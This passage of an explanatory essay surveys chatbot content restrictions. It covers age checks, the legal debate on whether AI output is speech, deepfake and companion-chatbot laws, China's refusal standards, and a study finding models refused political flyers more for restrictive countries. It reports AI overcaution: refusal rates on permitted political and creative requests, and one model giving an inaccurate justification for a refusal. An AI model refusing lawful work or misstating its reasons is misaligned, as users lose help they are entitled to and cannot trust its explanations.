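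OpenAI's system has already mistaken some adults for minors, and Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely* mentions their complaints. These adults can correct the mistake through Persona, an outside company that checks a selfie or an identity document.

Age checks reduce adults' privacy. In the same month that Altman announced the erotica plan, the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' identity photos from a contractor that handled age appeals. A person who writes erotica under a pen name may prefer a blander chatbot to proving who they are. A company can estimate ages from behaviour instead of asking for documents, but then it has to analyse how adults as well as children use the product. People seem to hold back more when they feel watched than when they meet a filter, so age checks meant to give adults more freedom of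 expression could discourage some of it.

*OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) lists the teen version's tighter limits on violence, self-harm, dangerous activities, and explicit sexual or graphic content. Most parents would welcome these limits, but a 17-year-old who writes horror stories may find the teen version less useful for editing than the adult one.

Elgan complains that adults get the less safe product. The teen version is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, so he argues that OpenAI knows how to remove a harmful feature and leaves it in for adults because it is profitable. He has a point about claims of affection, since a chatbot could stop making them outside fiction without restricting anyone's writing. His argument is weaker for violence and sex, because adults have good reasons to want material that a company withholds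 from children.

Sorting users correctly by age also achieves little if the teen version doesn't work. In October 2026, the child-safety group Common Sense Media published its tests of ChatGPT for Teens. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the guardrails were not working as OpenAI had promised. The group found failures in five key areas and called the product an unacceptable risk, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). By then, adults had been giving up some privacy to the age checks for months, but ChatGPT still did not offer them erotica.

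## What have courts and governments required?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits governments, not companies, so OpenAI could drop its plan for erotica. Congress could not simply forbid novelists to write erotica. Whether it could forbid chatbots to do so depends partly on whether the First Amendment protects text that no human wrote, which American courts have not settled.

### Is a model's output protected speech?

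When a law restricts protected speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The government must have a compelling reason and restrict no more speech than necessary. Few laws pass this test. Courts apply easier tests to other laws.

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, a 2024 law review article, Salib argues that a model's output is nobody's protected speech. The model has no constitutional rights. A corporation has free-speech rights only through the people in it, and an AI company builds its chatbot to say almost anything, including much that its employees have never considered or would reject. The output isn't the user's speech either, because people ask a chatbot for something they haven't already thought of. Salib compares the company to a parent, whose child's words are not the parent's own, and the user to one side of a conversation.

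Salib, who advises the Center for AI Safety, wants governments to be able to limit dangerous outputs before they cause a catastrophe. But he accepts that rules on output can burden people's rights. He would uphold a rule that limits what people can read from a chatbot if the government had a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason. For rules that limit people's use of chatbots as tools for their own writing, he would apply intermediate scrutiny, which is harder to pass than that test but easier than strict scrutiny.

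Suppose a state banned chatbots from writing stories about nurses who poison patients. In Salib's view, the chatbot's draft is nobody's speech, but a novelist who uses the chatbot could still challenge the ban. The novel would have full protection once the novelist had written it.

The argument is least convincing when it claims that companies express nothing through their models. That is true of most individual answers, but a company that trains its model to decline erotica, or to give both sides of a political dispute, makes a choice much like an editor's. A law that dictated those choices might restrict the company's own expression, even if a law about instructions for making weapons did not.

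Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued for broader protection in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They contended that outputs are often the speech of the people who created the model, and that users have their own rights to receive the text and to express themselves through the program.

Dobson Santiago (2026) argues in *The Listener's First Amendment* that a chatbot's readers have rights even though the chatbot has none. The analogy is to a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. The Americans who wanted to read it had their own constitutional rights, whether or not the foreign governments that sent it had any.

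Salib also accepts that readers have rights, so the disagreement is about how strong those rights are, which could decide real cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a critic named Branum, who warns that if outputs had no protection, a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders, or only marriages within one race. Under Salib's theory, users could still challenge such a rule, but the government could defend it more easily. Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) similarly argues that recognising outputs as speech is better than letting the government decide which ones to allow.

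Full protection could also go too far, because almost everything a chatbot does consists of words. Dobson Santiago therefore proposes protecting the ideas and information in a chatbot's output but not the product's design. A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever it communicates. But Dobson Santiago admits that if a chatbot keeps a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative messages, its defect is what it tells the teenager. At a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), the privacy lawyer Megan Iorio rejected both the view that all output is speech and the view that none of it is.

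### How American courts have ruled

In the best-known case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had had intimate, sexualised exchanges with one of its chatbots for months. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the company quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech", not speakers. Garcia's lawyers cited a 1980s case in which an appeals court refused to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat because a cat is not a person. That decision doesn't help much with chatbots, since the case didn't raise the question of whether people had a right to listen to Blackie.

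In May 2025 Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She left open whether the chatbot's output was speech, saying she was "not prepared" to hold that it was "at this stage" (WUFT, 2025), but ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech". She also let Garcia argue that the chatbot was a defective product and that Google shared responsibility for it. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

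In the same month as Conway's ruling, a Georgia judge decided *Walters v. OpenAI*. A radio host had sued for defamation after ChatGPT invented a story that he was an embezzler. Dobson Santiago explains that the judge ruled for OpenAI on three grounds: the statement had no defamatory meaning, the host could not show that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not recover damages. The judge applied a fault test that comes from the First Amendment, and so treated ChatGPT's output much like a newspaper's, but never decided whether the output was speech.

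In February 2026 a California court grouped about a dozen suits against OpenAI. In a Florida case, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026 the widow argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

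### Fake nudes and fake candidates

Legislators have mostly chosen narrower targets. The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent. It also covers fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real pictures. To convict someone over a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the picture is not a matter of public concern and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The Act exempts good-faith disclosures in medicine, science and education. It applies only to pictures, so it doesn't restrict explicit novels.

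Since May 2026, social networks and similar sites have also had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it. This part of the Act is riskier for satire. In July 2025 an episode of the cartoon *South Park* ended with a lifelike fake video of a naked Trump walking through a desert. A prosecution would probably fail, because mocking a president is a matter of public concern, but the removal rule has no exception for such matters. Before signing the Act, Trump told Congress that he would use it himself. If he complained about the video, a site could face a penalty for wrongly keeping it but none for removing it in good faith.

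Minnesota went further by making companies responsible for what their tools can create. It banned "nudification" after the flood of Grok images. The ban passed by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Website operators and software developers must not let users create a realistic image that adds an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the penalty as $500,000 per violation.

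Elon Musk's xAI sued in July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts free speech. The state replied in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* that legislatures are "not powerless" to stop the tools that spread such images. On 4 September a district judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Neither decision settled whether the law is constitutional.

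In *strict scrutiny*, Masnick and Gellis make one of the harsher criticisms of the law. Masnick thinks people should shun nudification apps and their users, but he calls the ban badly drafted and "ridiculously overbroad".

A large penalty can make a narrow ban broader in practice. Suppose xAI earns ten cents from a picture and faces a $500,000 penalty if the picture breaks the law. Allowing it makes financial sense only if the chance that it is illegal is below one in five million. A cautious company might therefore block swimwear, medical illustrations and life drawing as well as fake nudes.

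Satirists have also challenged laws on election deepfakes. A Minnesota law makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes within 90 days before an election without the consent of the person shown (The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026)). In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit left the law in force because one challenger had waited too long and the other, political commentator Christopher Kohls, had no standing to sue (Moreno (2026), *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes*). Kohls had more success in California, where a federal judge blocked most of a similar law in October 2024. The California law allowed satire only with a label, which would have filled the screen on Kohls's parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement.

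### Companion chatbots

New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to watch for signs that a user is suicidal and refer that person to a crisis service. The chatbot must also remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that it is not human. These requirements place almost no limits on what a writer can ask a chatbot to write.

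California's law, in force since January 2026, is stricter. Companies must have a procedure for preventing their companion chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. When they know a user is a minor, they must also give reminders every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

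The California law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship, which may include ChatGPT. It has no general exception for fiction. It exempts video game characters only if they can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, so a game about a suicidal friend would lose the exemption. A court might decide that the rule on suicide content covers only text that encourages suicide, not tragedies that depict it, but a company that wants to avoid lawsuits may restrict both anyway.

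### China's definition of safe text

China's government comes closest to defining which text is safe. Its rules of August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". According to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the rules also ban content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies must pass a security assessment before releasing services that could influence public opinion, and 238 services completed the filing process in 2024.

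A national standard in force since November 2025 sets numerical criteria for these general rules. It largely follows a 2024 technical document. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies use it to prepare for the assessment. Each company compiles its own keywords and test questions.

| What the standard covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Library of sensitive keywords | At least 10,000 |
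| Questions for testing answers | At least 2,000, with at least 90% of sampled answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, with at least 95% of a sample refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 500, with at most 5% of a sample refused |

Like other blocklists, the keyword library can catch harmless text. If it included "4 June", the date of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, it could also catch a story about a birthday party on that date.

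The last row is more unusual because it limits over-refusal. The questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model that refuses everything about politics, as Goody-2 does, would fail. But the answers must still comply with the content rules.

As with any filter, a model that only just meets both limits could still refuse more permitted questions than forbidden ones if forbidden ones are rare. If one question in a hundred were forbidden, the model would wrongly refuse about five permitted questions for every forbidden one it refused.

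Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five others, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. None of the other models refused more than 2.8% of the time. These rates can't be compared directly with the 95% in the standard, because the 145 questions include some that Chinese companies are allowed to answer.

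Some of the answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons, and a student who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt it.

The differences could come from training data, since decades of censorship have removed a great deal from the Chinese internet. Pan and Xu tested this by also asking the questions in English. The models refused somewhat less often in English, but the gap between Chinese and other models was much larger than the gap between languages. The gap between Chinese and other models was also smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so general technical weakness can't explain all of it.

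ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. This fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study does not establish a cause.

### Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, but mostly avoids listing forbidden subjects. It requires makers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the makers have to work out which outputs to rule out as a result. The Act also requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. For obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works, they can do this without spoiling the audience's enjoyment, which would suit a satirist much better than California's full-screen label.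 The Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, but not general chatbots that scientists use.

### Do restrictions cross borders?

A country's speech laws might also affect what chatbots write for people elsewhere. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (July 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but not one criticising the leaders of Thailand, Saudi Arabia or China.

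The finding comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 its researchers tested ten models from six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They asked the models about five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

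For each place, the researchers made seven kinds of request about four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. They repeated each request five times and received 13,524 replies. They wrote in English from an Australian internet address, used the developer interface, and turned off the cloud companies' extra filters.

| Request | Refused, five permissive places | Refused, five restrictive places |
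|---|---|---|
| Protest flyer or satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Argument for violence, or satire depicting it | 94% | 92% |

Only the requests for criticism showed a clear gap between leaders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Trump and one against Charles III in all five attempts. It refused all five times for King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia and President Xi Jinping of China. When it refused to write one against President Erdogan of Turkey, it claimed that its rule applied to any political figure "regardless of country". Grok 4 Fast refused none of the flyers or limericks.

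After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The plausible range is wide, from 2.8 to 27, because the study covered only ten places.

The models may not have been following foreign laws. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, above one of the restrictive places. Taiwanese law can't explain that, but the models may have learned to avoid subjects that are sensitive in China, or disputed territory in general.

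Concern for the user's safety could also explain part of the gap. The flyer request began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned. People can be imprisoned for handing out a flyer against the Thai king, but normally not for one against Charles III. Models also refused flyers more often than limericks. When they advised against protesting, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk for restrictive places, compared with 12% for permissive ones. The Board points out that such explanations are an unreliable guide to why a model does something, but a careful human adviser might have given the same warning.

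The Board worries that models might be less willing to help someone in Brisbane protest against the Chinese or Saudi government. That would be a clear case of one country's restrictions affecting people in another, but the researchers did not test it, because their flyers were for protests inside each country. If they repeated the requests with the protest in Brisbane and the models still refused, concern for the protester's safety would be a much weaker explanation.

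Governments can also influence chatbots through training data. ABC News describes a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English, it answered that people don't generally consider China one, while in Chinese it said that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, but a government that censors its own press may still affect what an American model tells people in other countries.

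The Board recommends that companies publish the demands they receive from governments and tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. This would help with restrictions a company has chosen to apply, but less with those a model has learned from its training data, because the company may not know they exist.

### Narrow bans and general duties

Rules differ greatly in how much lawful writing they put at risk.

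| Rule | What a company must do | Lawful work most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Remove intimate pictures of real people on request | Some satirical pictures |
| New York's companion law | Respond to signs that a user is suicidal | Very little |
| California's companion law | Prevent content about suicide and self-harm | Fiction about suicide, if courts read the rule broadly |
| Negligence lawsuits | Take reasonable care against foreseeable harm | Any dark subject, depending on judges and juries |
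| China's 2023 rules | Prevent content that harms the nation's image, among other things | Political writing of almost any kind |

A narrow ban lets companies and writers work out in advance what is forbidden. A company may still block some legal material, especially if the penalties are high, but its mistakes will stay close to the banned subject. A law about nude pictures, for example, gives nobody a reason to cut a murder from a novel.

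Under a general duty to be safe, a company has to guess what a regulator or jury will later consider unsafe. A jury in a negligence case hears about one death in detail but nothing about the thousands of people the same model helped. The jury may find the product defective without saying which replies would have been acceptable, so the company's simplest precaution is to make the model refuse whole subjects. China's ban on harming the nation's image is worse for writers, because an honest novel about a corrupt official could break it.

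But narrow bans miss many harms. Many of Grok's pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear, and most of those would fall outside the Take It Down Act, which covers nudity and sexual acts. Legislators also can't list in advance every way a chatbot might harm a lonely teenager over several months, but a general duty can cover harms they didn't foresee.

Some duties avoid much of this trade-off because they don't tell a company which text to block. New York requires crisis referrals, which can be added to a conversation without removing the story. California also requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which lets outsiders criticise the assessments without the state deciding what text is allowed.

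A government could also limit how often companies refuse lawful requests, as China's standard does. The Take It Down Act, the companion laws and the AI Act set no such limit, so they give companies a reason to block harmful material but little reason to avoid blocking harmless material. In the United States, such a limit might violate the First Amendment, because it would force companies to produce text they would rather not produce.
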